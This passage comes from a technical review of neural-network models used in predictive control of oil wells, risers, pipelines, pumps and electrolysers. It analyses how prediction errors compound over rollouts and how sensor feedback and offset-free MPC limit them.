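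The researchers also altered the equations used in training. They replaced the formula for friction in the tubing, which contains a logarithm, with a cubic polynomial, and limited the Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent the flow is) to the range over which they had fitted the polynomial. Simulations with the two formulas showed no noticeable difference. Inside each square root, they replaced any value below 0.001 with 0.001, because a single impossible prediction early in training would otherwise produce an undefined number and ruin the run. As a result, the network learns from altered equations in states where the true equations have no solution.

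The finished PINC has six hidden layers of 30 neurons. The researchers trained it on 1,000 points for the initial condition and 10,000 for the residual, drawn from the ranges of masses that the well can reach, excluding infeasible combinations. The separate network for bottom-hole pressure has four layers of 30 neurons and learns from pressures calculated with the well equations. It also predicts the gas injection rate and the production of gas and liquid. Because it is separate, engineers can add another output without repeating the much slower PINC training.

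### From one step to fifty

Kittelsen and colleagues validated the network on 100 random points, where its mean squared error one step ahead was 0.00000143 in the scaled units it uses for the masses. They then ran 100 rollouts of 3,000 seconds each, changing the valve openings at random every minute and giving the network only the starting state and the valve sequence. The average error in these rollouts was 0.00994.

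Dividing one figure by the other suggests that the error grew 7,000-fold, but the two metrics are different. If $e$ is the vector of errors in the three masses, the one-step figure is the average of $\lVert e\rVert^2/3$, and the rollout figure is the average of $\lVert e\rVert/3$. Converting the one-step figure to the rollout metric gives

$$\tfrac13\sqrt{3\times 0.00000143}\approx 0.00069, \qquad \frac{0.00994}{0.00069}\approx 14$$

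The average of a set of sizes never exceeds their root mean square, so the true ratio is at least 14. This assumes that the double bars mean Euclidean length, as the paper defines them for the one-step metric. But the paper calls the rollout metric an integral of absolute error. If the bars there mean a sum of absolute values, the one-step figure becomes 0.0012 and the ratio is at least 8.

A ratio between 8 and 14 is modest for fifty steps. If every step added the same error and the dynamics neither amplified nor shrank it, the average over the rollout would be about 25 times the one-step error. If all the errors had the same sign, a 14-fold increase would match an amplification factor of about 0.96 per step, and an 8-fold increase a factor of about 0.90. Either increase would also match a factor of 1 if some errors cancelled. With a factor of 1.1 and no cancellation, the average would be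 nearly 250 times the one-step error. On average, errors in this simulated well accumulated without growing explosively.

The average error over a rollout is lower than the error at its end. Under the steady growth just described, the error at step fifty would be one and a half to two times the average. These late predictions also count most in the gas-lift controller's plan.

The pressure error is easier to interpret because it is in physical units. It averaged 0.3087 bar, which includes both the accumulated error in the masses and the pressure network's own error. An error of 0.31 bar corresponds to about 0.08 kilograms of production per second, or 0.5% of the flow at 95 bar. That is small for forecasting production but more significant for the control task, in which the target pressure changes in steps of 2 bar.

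### Three wells, three error levels

The researchers trained separate networks for two further wells, which they made by changing the parameters of the first.

| | Well 1 | Well 2 | Well 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubing length (m) | 2,048 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Average state error in rollouts | 0.00994 | 0.00448 | 0.00185 |
| Standard deviation across rollouts | 0.00621 | 0.00345 | 0.000325 |
| Average pressure error (bar) | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.066 |

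The same method, with the same network design, gave errors that differ by a factor of about five between wells. Kittelsen and colleagues report the one-step error only for Well 1, so readers cannot tell whether the network for Well 3 was more accurate at each step or whether that well's dynamics amplified errors less. Which explanation is right would matter to an engineer applying the method to a fourth well, because more training can reduce one-step errors but not how much the well's dynamics amplify them.

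The error also varies widely within a single well. In Well 1 the standard deviation was more than half the average error, and the highest error was 0.0332, over three times the average. A controller acts on one plan at a time, so an occasional bad rollout is more relevant to safety than the average over a hundred rollouts.

### Tracking a pressure target

In the closed-loop test, the controller had to follow a target pressure that moved in steps of 2 bar between 95 and 99 bar. With the network as its model, the average tracking error was 0.038 bar, about an eighth of the pressure error in the rollouts. The two errors are not directly comparable, because the tracking error is measured against the target rather than a prediction, and the controller starts each plan from a fresh measurement.

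The comparison controller used the true equations and had a larger tracking error, 0.058 bar, but it simplified the equations in two ways that introduce error. Every minute, it replaced them with a straight-line approximation around the current state, which gets worse as the plan moves away from that state. It then predicted each following minute by multiplying the approximate rate of change by 60 seconds. The larger tracking error therefore does not show that the network was a better model than the equations. A fairer benchmark would be a nonlinear controller that solves the original equations accurately at every step. Antonelo and colleagues used such a benchmark for the four tanks, and it did slightly better than the network.

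Kittelsen and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% to the measured masses. The network's controller now had the larger average error, 0.339 bar against 0.297 for the other controller. The gap is about twice the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.02 bar for both controllers. In the one noisy run that the paper plots, the order was reversed, with 0.317 bar for the network's controller and 0.327 for the other.

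Noise raised the network controller's error about ninefold. A 5% error in the starting state is far larger than any error the network adds in one step, so measurement quality mattered more than model quality under these conditions. The paper does not explain why noise hurt the network's controller more. Noisy measurements may sometimes have placed the starting state outside the region covered by the training data, where the network's predictions are unreliable but a linear approximation still behaves predictably.

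### Choosing a network without rollouts

Antonelo and colleagues selected their networks by rollout error, whereas Kittelsen and colleagues used one-step error to avoid taking square roots of negative numbers.

That difficulty is real, since the published riser code that Karacelik and Holden examined also fails without its lower bounds on the gas mass, the liquid mass or the liquid level. But it is not a strong reason to skip the test. The network contains only sums, products and a smooth function that accepts any number, so its rollouts cannot crash. The square roots are in the equations, which the researchers need only to produce the reference trajectories. Those trajectories do not depend on the network under test, so the researchers could have simulated a set once, discarded the infeasible ones and reused the rest for every candidate. They did produce 100 such trajectories for the final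 evaluation. If a candidate network's own predictions drift towards impossible masses, that is a good reason to reject it.

One-step validation gives a steadier score than rollouts do. In the 2021 paper, the rollout score fluctuated during training, partly because it was computed from fewer points. But one-step validation can replace rollouts only if good one-step predictions lead to good rollouts.

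That holds, by the error bound derived earlier, if the one-step error is small at every state the rollout visits, the rollout stays in the region the training data cover, and the amplification is modest. The validation set checks the one-step error only loosely, because the prediction depends on five numbers (three masses and two valve openings) and 100 random points amount to two or three values along each. Kittelsen and colleagues limit their assumption to starting states within the chosen domain, but nothing in the network keeps its predictions inside that domain.

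Amplification is the most doubtful condition for this well. With a one-step error of 0.0012, the bound after fifty steps is 0.03 at an amplification factor of 0.96, 0.06 at 1, and 0.25 at 1.05. According to Jahanshahi and colleagues, with the gas-lift choke 40% open, the model well becomes unstable once the production choke is more than 30% open. Beyond that, small differences grow. Kittelsen's master's thesis, on which the paper builds, describes the modelled well as unstable (Kittelsen (2022), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*). But the rollout tests changed both valves at random every minute, so the well probably never stayed long in any one condition. A plan that holds the production choke at 60% for fifty minutes could be a harder test. The closed-loop runs may not have covered this case either, because their target pressures were between 95 and 99 bar, which tends to go with a more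 closed choke than the 88.6 bar bottom-hole pressure at Jahanshahi and colleagues' unstable operating point.

Even if all three conditions hold, ranking the candidates by one-step score may give the wrong order. Two networks with the same one-step mean squared error can differ greatly in a rollout, because errors that keep the same sign add up, while errors of varying sign partly cancel. A single rollout is usually enough to show the difference.

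The assumption was reasonable for the networks that the researchers finally chose, since the rollouts on random valve sequences were fairly accurate. That accuracy is weaker evidence about the plans an optimiser would select. *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation* (Adebiyi, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated natural-gas network. The surrogate passed its accuracy checks on held-out data, yet 71% of the compressor schedules that the optimiser chose with it broke the minimum pressure limit, against a nominal tolerance of 1%. The optimiser tended to choose schedules for which the surrogate overestimated the safety margin. These were steady-state schedules, so the failure occurred without any chaining of predictions. In a controller with a fifty-step rollout, the same selection effect would add to the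 compounding error.

### A plant made of the same equations

In every gas-lift test, the plant was a Runge-Kutta simulation of the same equations that the network had learned. Kittelsen and colleagues acknowledge that they treat these equations as a perfect description of the well. Their error figures therefore measure how accurately the network solves the equations, and exclude any difference between the equations and a real well. Unlike the four-tank study, theirs has no test in which the plant's parameters differ from the model's.

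The difference could be substantial. Jahanshahi and colleagues fitted the equations to a test case in OLGA, a detailed commercial simulator of oil and gas flow in pipes. They could not add the gas-lift choke to the OLGA model, so they used a constant gas supply there and added the choke only to their simplified equations. The network's controller moves two valves, and one of them, the gas-lift choke, is therefore missing from the OLGA model.

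The equations also contain a simplification that a controller could exploit. To avoid a circular calculation, Jahanshahi and colleagues computed the gas velocity in the tubing from the gas entering the top of the annulus, assuming that the two flows are equal on average. Opening the gas-lift choke therefore changes the friction in the tubing immediately, whereas in a real well the change would first have to pass through two kilometres of annulus. The network learned this instant response and the simulated plant has it too, so relying on it does not hurt a controller's performance in the test. On a real well, the controller's predictions would be wrong from the first step.

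### Later work on gas-lifted wells

The same research group has since applied a version of PINC that avoids feeding predictions back to pipelines (Miyatake, Camponogara and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Control of Single-Phase Flow Systems*). Researchers elsewhere have kept the chained version, but *Generalizable and Fast Surrogates* (2025), a paper on controlling soft robots, reports that training it takes several days and is especially demanding for systems with several states. Training a new network for each well, as the gas-lift study did, would therefore be slow. Ban and Pfeiffer (2023) took a different approach to modelling a gas-lifted well in *Physics-Informed Gas Lifting Oil Well Modelling using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They argue that neither pure physics nor a pure black-box model describes oil wells accurately enough, because measurements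 are uncertain and the physical equations need empirical knowledge.

Machine learning is already used on real gas-lifted wells, but for a different task. *A Machine-Learning-Based Gas Lift Optimization Workflow for Unconventional Fields* (Miao, Vendetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ExxonMobil uses on more than 200 wells in the Bakken oil field in the United States. In a pilot on 30 wells, production rose by more than 5% on average. The model forecasts each well's performance curve, which shows how much the well produces at different rates of gas injection, and an optimiser divides the available gas between the wells. The system sets injection rates but does not plan valve movements minute by minute, so its success is not evidence that fifty-step rollouts work in the field.

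Test results on field data can also depend heavily on how the data are split. The thesis *Hybrid Framework for Gas Lift Optimization* trained several models to predict production from real gas-lifted wells. The models explained about 97% of the variation when the data were split at random, so that every well appeared in both the training and test sets. They failed on several wells when the author held out one whole well at a time.

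## What do studies of pumps, risers, pipelines and electrolysers show?

Published studies of neural predictive control may measure prediction error against a recording from a real pump, a simulator or, in one case, the network itself. Two studies can therefore report equally small errors but provide very different amounts of evidence. The table orders the usual tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Where the true next state comes from | What the test can reveal |
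|---|---|---|
| One-step validation | Simulator or recorded data, with a fresh start at every step | New one-step errors |
| Open-loop rollout | Simulator or recorded data, over many steps | Accumulated errors, for the inputs chosen |
| Closed loop with the learned model as plant | The network itself | Faults in the optimiser, but no prediction errors |
| Closed loop on the simulator behind the training | The equations the network learned | Errors at the states the optimiser steers towards |
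| Closed loop on a more detailed simulator | Equations the network did not learn | Part of the plant-model mismatch |
| Closed loop on the real plant | The physical system | All of the above, plus faulty sensors, sticking valves and wear |

The tests are ranked by how much of the finished controller they exercise, regardless of where the data came from. Running the controller on its own network ranks above an open-loop rollout because it uses the optimiser, but it is a weaker test of prediction. Comparing a rollout with recordings from a real well involves no controller, but it includes the real plant's behaviour, which a closed loop on a simulator leaves out. The gas-lift study by Kittelsen and colleagues got as far as a closed-loop test on the equations the network had learned.

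### A riser controller that runs on its own network

Severe slugging can develop where a pipeline slopes down to the foot of a vertical riser. When the gas flow is too weak to carry the liquid upwards, liquid collects at the low point and blocks the pipe. Gas pressure builds behind the blockage until it drives the liquid up the riser in one surge, and the cycle starts again. The surges can flood equipment, speed up corrosion and erosion, or force a shutdown. Operators usually partly close the choke valve at the top of the riser, which steadies the flow but reduces production by raising the back pressure on the reservoir. A good controller would keep the flow steady with the valve as open as possible.

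Karacelik and Holden simulated a 4.3-kilometre pipeline and a 300-metre riser with a simplified set of equations. They ran the simulation for 11 valve openings between 0.5 (half open) and 1, recording 501 samples each time. Their network predicts the liquid outflow $y$ a tenth of a second ahead by adding a small change to the present value:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,\big(f(h_t) + g(h_t)\,u_t\big)$$

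Here $h_t$ is the window of the last 16 samples, $u_t$ is the valve opening, and $f$ and $g$ are the network's two outputs. The outflow and the opening are expressed in standard deviations from their averages in the training data.

The outflow usually changes little in a tenth of a second, so even a network that always returned zero for $f$ and $g$ would have a small one-step error. This was a good reason to train on 8-step rollouts instead. The mean squared error over those rollouts levelled off at about 0.020, which means a typical error of 0.14 standard deviations within the first 0.8 seconds.

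If errors neither grow nor fade over the controller's 40-step plan, an average error of 0.14 standard deviations over eight steps corresponds to about 1.1 at step 40 when all the errors have the same sign, and about 0.4 when their signs vary at random. Karacelik and Holden report neither a 40-step rollout nor an error on held-out runs, so these estimates cannot be checked against their results.

The closed-loop test lasted 30 simulated seconds. The controller brought the outflow to a constant target in 15 to 18 seconds, without overshoot and with smooth valve movements. But after each optimisation, the program advanced the learned network by one step and treated the result as the plant's next state. The plant $f$ in the error recursion is then the network $F$, and the recursion becomes

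$$e_{k+1} = \lVert F(\hat x_k, u_k) - F(x_k, u_k) \rVert, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

The plan and the "plant" start from the same state and follow the same function, so the error is zero at every step, for any horizon and any network.

If the network had wrongly learned that closing the valve increases outflow, the optimiser would close the valve, the predicted outflow would rise to the target, and the plot would look just as smooth. On a real riser, the same controller would move the valve the wrong way. The test shows only that the solver can steer this network and that the cost function produces gentle valve movements. Karacelik and Holden conclude that the framework can accurately reproduce and control the slugging dynamics, which goes well beyond this evidence. They acknowledge that the approach still needs validation against laboratory and field measurements, but they do not list the network's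 use as the plant among the limitations.

The test also lasted only 30 seconds, which may be too short to contain one complete slug cycle. With the constants in the paper, liquid enters the pipeline at about 0.053 cubic metres per second, so filling the riser and the pipe at its top, which together hold 3.1 cubic metres, would take about a minute from empty. The controller's 4-second plan covers only a small part of a cycle.

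### What the riser network knows about its valve

The paper gives two different limits for the controller's input. The formula that enforces the limit keeps $u$ between −1 and 1, whereas the list of controller settings gives −2 to 2. The training data cover openings from 0.5 to 1. Whether the controller stays within them depends on the units, which the paper does not state for the limits. If the 11 openings were evenly spaced, their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation 0.158, which gives these ranges of valve opening:

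| Stated limit | If $u$ is the valve opening itself | If $u$ is in standardised units |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 0.43 to 1.07 |

Only the narrower limit in standardised units keeps the controller within the training data. The wider limit in standardised units would allow a valve to be slightly more than fully open, and either limit in physical units would allow a negative opening. Karacelik and Holden write that their program standardises inputs before the network uses them, which suggests that the limits are in physical units. The prediction formula is linear in $u$ for a given history, so it does not rule out a negative opening.

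A more serious problem may be that the training data contain no valve movements. The description of runs for "11 different valve openings" suggests that the valve stayed at one setting throughout each run. If so, the past openings in the window are always the same as the current one, and training could not separate the immediate effect of the valve, $g$, from everything else, $f$. The researchers checked that the predicted outflow responds to the valve by computing the network's sensitivity in two ways and comparing the results. Both calculations use the same network, so their agreement shows that the sensitivity was computed correctly, but not that a real riser would respond by the same amount or even in the same direction.

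The simulator that generated the training data is uncertain too. Karacelik and Holden changed a published riser model to make it more realistic, and the new version predicts about half the outflow of the original. They left out friction losses and did not tune the model to match other simulations. To support the lower figure, they cite laboratory measurements by Li, Chen, Du and Han, who found that the OLGA simulator predicted about twice the outflow they measured. If a simulator were off by that much, a surrogate that reproduced it exactly would still be wrong from the first step.

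### Submersible pumps: from simulated wells to real data

An electric submersible pump is a motor-driven pump inside a well that lifts the liquid when the reservoir's own pressure is too low. Neural predictive control of these pumps was first studied in simulators. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of Electrical Submersible Pumps* (Jordanou, Osnes and colleagues, 2022) used echo state networks, which have an internal memory that they update at every step. Training is fast because it adjusts only the output weights and leaves the connections inside that memory at their random starting values.

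The researchers built two controllers. One used the full network in single shooting, and the other replaced it with a linear approximation along the predicted trajectory. Both performed well on simulated wells and gave similar control, but the linear approximation needed less computation. Both also included a filter that corrects for modelling errors, so the results do not show how accurate the network's predictions were on their own.

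In *Recurrent Deep Learning Models for Multi-step Ahead Prediction*, Santana, Rebello and colleagues (2025) trained networks on operating records from a pump in an offshore oil field, but did not include a controller. To their knowledge, they were the first to demonstrate deep-learning predictions on real data from such a system. Earlier neural models of these pumps were trained on data from mechanistic simulators.

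Records from real plants contain little information about dynamics. Plants run at fixed set points for long periods, and changing the set points just to collect data is expensive and risky. Santana and colleagues found that only a small part of the record was useful, mostly from startups and shutdowns. Operators probably follow much the same procedure at every startup, so a network can predict startups well by recognising the procedure. The records may contain few of the input combinations that an optimiser would try.

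The researchers trained a separate LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with a memory designed to retain information over many steps, for each of two target variables. Each LSTM reads a window of 12 time steps and predicts the target variable for the last four. For the two inputs that operators control, it receives the real values for all 12 steps. For the target variable, it receives measurements for the first eight steps and the latest measurement repeated for the last four. The network never receives its own predictions as inputs, so it is closer to a direct multi-step predictor than to a one-step predictor in a rollout. An error can still pass from one future step to the next through the network's memory.

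On later data that the network had not seen, the mean absolute error was 0.00122 for the first variable and 0.0023 for the second. Santana and colleagues normalised the variables and the time axis to protect confidential information, so the errors have no physical units and the length of the four steps is unknown. If the normalised scale runs from 0 to 1, the errors are 0.12% and 0.23% of the range. A rule that repeats the last measurement would also have a very small error whenever the pump runs steadily, but the paper does not report that rule's error.

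Santana and colleagues' main conclusion is that training must match the model's later use, because they argue that a network trained on single steps may fail when it has to predict several. This is plausible, but they report no result for a network trained on single steps to compare with theirs. They also give only one average error over all four steps, so readers cannot see whether the error is larger at the fourth step than at the first.

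Predictions of the second variable also showed a slight bias, visible in the plot over time. In a controller, this would probably cause a steady offset from the target, like the one in the four-tank test. Santana and colleagues consider the mismatch small enough for predictive control and expect little benefit from a better model. They support this with a study of building controllers, but buildings may tolerate different errors than wells do. Their claim is a judgement, since they did not test it in closed loop.

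### A pipeline model that does not feed predictions back

The state of a gas-lifted well fits into three masses. A pipe has a pressure and a velocity at every point along its length, and a PINC that took this whole profile as input would be much harder to train. Miyatake and colleagues replaced the profile with a single number, the outlet pressure that the controller set in the previous interval. They assume that the pipe has already settled into the steady flow for that pressure. One network learns the steady flow for each outlet pressure. Another learns how the flow changes when the outlet pressure moves from its previous value to a new one. For interval $i$ the prediction is

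$$\hat y_i = f(u_{i-1}, u_i)$$

The inputs include no predicted states, so an error in one interval cannot carry over to the next. Miyatake and colleagues list the lack of error accumulation among their main contributions.

The tests used a 100-metre water pipe and a 2-kilometre gas pipeline, both simulated with a numerical solver for the same equations the networks had learned. In open-loop simulations over a series of intervals, each long enough for the flow to settle, the typical error in pressure and velocity was 4% to 6% of the signal's standard deviation. The network ran 38 times faster than the solver for water and 188 times faster for gas. Some accuracy was lost when the starting state passed from one network to the other. For gas velocity, the steady-flow network had an average error of 1.1%, but the network for changing flow had an error of 3.9% at the start of an interval.

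The method fails when the pipe has not settled by the time the next interval begins, because the network then starts from a state that the pipe is not in. For the water pipe, the paper's constants show how much this matters. If we neglect friction, the flow approaches its steady value exponentially with time constant

$$\tau = \rho L_p k = 1000 \times 100 \times 10^{-5} = 1 \text{ second}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $L_p$ the length of the pipe and $k$ the constant that links inflow velocity to the pressure difference at the inlet. After 10 seconds, the length of the intervals in the open-loop test, less than 0.01% of a change remains to be completed. After one second, 37% remains.

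The closed-loop controller for the water pipe makes a new decision every second. Miyatake and colleagues report larger deviations at this interval and rely on new measurements to correct them. The controller plans ten steps but lets the outlet pressure change only in the first two. From the third step on, $u_{i-1}$ and $u_i$ are equal, and the network returns the steady flow for equal inputs. Eight of the ten predictions therefore describe a pipe that has already settled, which the paper does not discuss.

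This is nearly true in the water pipe, because only about 14% of the last change remains at the end of the third second and 5% at the end of the fourth. The test also limited the controller to changing the pressure at the gauge by at most 4 bar per minute, which keeps the pipe close to the steady state that the model assumes. During a steady ramp at that rate, the neglected remainder causes an error of only about 0.014 bar. The same network would make larger errors if the controller could change the pressure faster.

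The gas pipeline is a less favourable case because the network's predictions are for a settled pipeline, and the 10 seconds between controller updates are too short for the effect of a change at the outlet to reach the far end and return. At the reference density in the paper, pressure waves travel at roughly 290 metres per second and take about seven seconds to cross the 2-kilometre pipeline once.

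The assumption holds when the pipe's state at the end of an interval barely depends on its state at the start. But in such a plant, a network that fed its predictions back would also accumulate hardly any error, because the amplification factor over each interval would be close to zero. The method's main practical benefit is therefore a smaller network that is easier to train.

The assumption fails where error accumulation is a serious problem. In a slugging riser, or a gas-lifted well with casing heading, the pipe cycles between almost empty and full at the same valve opening, so the previous valve setting gives very little information about the present state. Even a stable well slowly departs from the model, because its steady flow at a given outlet pressure depends on the reservoir pressure. The networks learned that pressure as a constant, but it falls as the reservoir produces.

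### A self-loop network for electrolysers

A proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolyser uses electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. This also produces heat, and high temperatures or large temperature differences damage the membrane. In *Self-loop physics-informed neural network for model predictive control of PEM electrolyzers*, Zerrougui, Li and Hissel trained a PINC on a thermal model with three states: the temperatures of the water entering the electrolyser, the water leaving it, and the coolant leaving the heat exchanger. The controller sets two water flows, while the current varies with the supply of renewable power. The network predicts one second ahead, and the controller plans ten steps ahead.

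The researchers then ran the network on its own output for 40 seconds, with randomly changing flows and current, and compared the result with a Runge-Kutta solution of the same equations. The root-mean-square errors of the three temperatures were 0.026, 0.041 and 0.025 kelvin, and the plots showed no visible drift. This rollout was four times longer than the controller's plan, which made it a much better check than the one in the riser study. The paper does not give a one-step error, so we do not know by what factor the error grew.

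Two features of the test make the result less general. First, the 40-second rollout probably covers only part of the system's slow temperature response. With the paper's constants, heat exchange alone would give time constants of about 160 seconds for the coolant and about 1,000 seconds for the water entering the electrolyser, though water flow shortens both. Second, the rollout took place far from the normal operating point. In the plots, the water enters at 344 to 348 kelvin, while the controller's target is 315 kelvin.

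Zerrougui and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee stability, but they argue that training on the physical equations has a stabilising effect and limits error growth. This is partly right. A network that satisfies the equations closely makes small one-step errors, and its amplification factor should be close to the plant's. But if the plant amplifies differences, a faithful network will too. The researchers could not have seen this with their thermal model, which is slow and stable. They also did not compare their network with one trained without the equations.

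They simulated 1,000 seconds of closed-loop operation in three cases: a nearly constant current, a current that varied between 5 and 50 amperes, and a temperature target that rose and fell by half a kelvin. In the third case, the temperature stayed within 0.1 kelvin of its target. In the first two, the network's controller settled faster and overshot less than a pair of PI (proportional-integral) controllers, which react to the present deviation from the target and the sum of past deviations. This comparison shows the benefit of planning ahead but not how accurate the network was, because the researchers did not report how well the same predictive controller tracked its targets with the original equations.

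The paper does not specify what supplied the next state in these runs. The thermal equations most likely did, in which case this was a closed-loop test on the equations the network learned. If the network itself supplied it, the results would have the same weakness as those for the riser.

The network's clearest advantage was speed. In the constant-current run, the controller needed 874 seconds of computing time with the network and 4,443 seconds with the Runge-Kutta solver. The controller had to make one decision per second, so the solver was more than four times too slow for real-time use. With the network, each decision took 0.87 seconds on average, which was fast enough but left little spare time for a difficult optimisation.

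### How far ahead does each plan look?

The number of chained predictions is a poor guide to how demanding a test is. A plan of 40 steps may cover almost none of a plant's behaviour, while ten steps may cover all of it. It is more useful to compare the time the plan covers with the time the plant needs to respond:

| Plant | Steps in the plan | Time covered | Time scale of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
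| Riser | 40 | 4 seconds | About a minute to fill with liquid |
| Water pipe | 10 | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Electrolyser | 10 | 10 seconds | Probably minutes |

In the water pipe, old errors die out well within the plan. In the electrolyser, the rollout is too short for errors to fade much, but also too short for temperatures to move far from their starting point. The riser could be the difficult case, because a slug can break loose within seconds, and a network that gets the moment wrong would mispredict the rest of the plan. But the closed-loop test in the riser study contains no prediction error.

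The gas-lifted well is harder to predict than the water pipe or the electrolyser because its plan covers 50 minutes and it is at risk of casing heading. Low errors in those two systems are therefore weak evidence that a long plan for such a well would be accurate.

### Predictive controllers on physical equipment

None of the papers on the riser, the pipes or the electrolyser reports a test on a physical plant or on a simulator more detailed than the equations used in training. Some controllers with simpler models have been tested in one of these ways. *Nonlinear model predictive control of a Hammerstein Weiner model* (2019) reports tests of a controller on an experimental rig for managed pressure drilling, a technique that keeps the pressure in a well high enough to hold back fluids in the surrounding rock but low enough not to fracture it. The controller did better than a PI controller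 in normal operation, after a pump failure and during a gas kick, when gas from the rock enters the well. While fluid was entering the well, it switched from regulating pressure to balancing the flow in and out.

A Hammerstein-Wiener model consists of a linear dynamic model between two fixed nonlinear functions, one applied to the input and the other to the output. Only the linear part carries state from one time step to the next, so an engineer can calculate its poles and know before testing whether an error in that state will fade or grow during a rollout. A neural one-step predictor has no single set of poles, because its response to a small error depends on its current state.

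Predictive control has also worked on a producing well. Karacelik and Holden cite Diehl and colleagues (2019), who reported a 10% increase in production from an ultra-deepwater Petrobras well. Simple feedback loops regulated the well, and a linear predictive controller supervised them to suppress slugging. This makes prediction easier, because the model describes a well that the feedback loops already hold steady, where small differences tend to fade.

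## How much of the error does sensor feedback remove?

A predictive controller applies only the first input of each plan, then starts a new rollout from the next measurement, so the error built up over one rollout does not carry into the next. In the error bound, a good measurement resets the inherited error $e_k$ to zero at every step, but does not reduce $\varepsilon$, the new error the model makes in each step.

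### A wrong model, with and without a sensor

A single-state plant is enough to show the effect. Let the plant be $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$ and the controller's model $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + u_k$. The target is 0 and the state starts at 1. Without control, the plant reaches 6.2 after ten steps, while the model predicts 2.6.

Suppose the controller's objective penalises only the distance from the target. According to the model, the best plan is to apply $u = -1.1x$ now, which should bring the state exactly to 0, and nothing afterwards. The plant ends up at $1.2 - 1.1 = 0.1$ instead. The controller measures 0.1, plans again and applies −0.11, which takes the plant to 0.01. The state shrinks tenfold at every step, although the model has not been corrected.

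| State of the plant | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Feedback at every step | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Sensor lost after the first move | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Feedback, with a constant disturbance of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the third row, the sensor fails right after the first move. The controller can only continue with its plan, which has no further input because the model predicts the state is already 0. The remaining 0.1 grows by 20% a step and is back to about 0.5 by step ten.

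Feedback does not have to arrive at every step. If the sensor reports only every 13th step, the state still shrinks a little from one report to the next, because $0.1 \times 1.2^{12}$ is about 0.89. If it reports only every 14th step, the state grows. The model could also be much less accurate. With a report at every step, the rule $u = -1.1x$ stabilises any plant whose true coefficient lies between 0.1 and 2.1, including plants whose open-loop rollouts would look nothing like the model's.

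### Why distant predictions matter less

In this example the first input depends only on the first prediction. Most controllers also penalise the input or its changes, which makes the first input depend on the whole rollout. Errors late in the rollout can therefore affect the plant, but their effect is usually weakened.

If the controller for the same model minimizes the sum of $x^2 + u^2$ over a long horizon, the optimal plan, which has a standard formula for linear models, multiplies the predicted state by 0.40 at each step. The effect of a prediction error on the first input shrinks by the same factor for each step later that the error enters. An error at the tenth step therefore changes the first input about 4,000 times less than an equal error at the first step. The controller has nine more moves to correct for the later error, so the first input needs to change very little.

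This protection is weaker when the controller is more cautious. If the penalty on the input is a hundred times larger, the factor rises to 0.87, and an error at the tenth step counts for 30% as much as one at the first. The gas-lift controller penalises abrupt valve movements and weights the last five of its fifty steps heavily, and both choices give distant predictions more influence. A limit that the plan reaches late in the horizon, such as the platform's gas-processing capacity, can have the same effect, because the controller may have to adjust its early moves to stay within it.

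Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, prove a related result for nonlinear plants. They bound how much the optimal cost can change when the plant ends up slightly away from the predicted state. Comparing two rollouts step by step over the whole horizon usually gives a bound that grows without limit as the horizon gets longer, because it contains powers of the amplification factor. The proof therefore compares them only over the first $N_0$ steps and replaces the rest with an upper limit on the remaining cost, which shrinks geometrically with $N_0$ because an optimal plan moves the state towards the target. Choosing the best $N_0$ gives one bound that holds for every horizon, including an infinite one, whereas earlier bounds worsened as the horizon grew.

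### The offset that remains

In the last row of the table, a constant disturbance of 0.1 acts on the plant, such as an inflow that the model leaves out. The state now settles at 0.11. At every step the model predicts 0, the sensor reads 0.11, and the controller applies the same input, so the state stays at 0.11.

A wrong coefficient can cause a steady offset even without a disturbance. If the target is 1 instead of 0, the controller applies $u = 1 - 1.1x$ and the plant settles at 1.11. The plant in the second row converged to its target only because that target was 0, the one state at which this model is exact. The steady offset that Antonelo and colleagues saw in their tank levels probably arose this way.

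The usual remedy is for the controller to estimate the repeated error and correct for it. The controller adds a term $d$ to its model, which becomes $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + u_k + d$, and after each measurement it sets $d$ to the difference between the measured state and what the model predicted without $d$. The input becomes $u = -1.1x - d$. Starting from 1 with the disturbance of 0.1, the state then goes to 0.2, −0.08, −0.028 and 0.005, and on to 0. It overshoots to −0.08 because the controller corrected for the full first estimate of $d$, which was 0.2. Half of that came from the wrong coefficient, whose effect shrinks as the state approaches 0.

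Control engineers call this offset-free MPC. *Offset-free model predictive control* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) describes its general form. An estimator infers the state and the disturbance from past measurements. A separate calculation then finds the steady state and inputs that would reach the target despite that disturbance, and the optimiser steers the plant there. The method typically needs at least as many disturbance terms as measured outputs, and at least as many inputs as tracked quantities. A gas-lifted well with two valves and one target pressure meets the second condition.

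The offset disappears completely only if the target and the real disturbances settle to constant values. The estimated disturbance shifts the model's steady states but barely changes its predictions of how the plant moves between them. In a surging well, the mismatch between model and plant probably changes throughout the cycle, so the estimate would always lag behind it.

Removing the offset can also reduce stability. In the example, the controller without the disturbance estimate is stable for true plant coefficients between 0.1 and 2.1. With the estimate, the range narrows to 0.6 to 2.1, because the controller now reacts to the previous step's mistake as well as to the present state. For two decades, researchers mostly assumed that the closed loop was stable and proved that the offset then vanishes. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) makes the same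 observation about almost all earlier schemes. Kuntz and Rawlings give the first general stability proof for nonlinear offset-free MPC. It requires quadratic costs, differentiable plant and model equations, a reliable estimator, a steady state kept slightly inside the output limits, and a sufficiently small mismatch.

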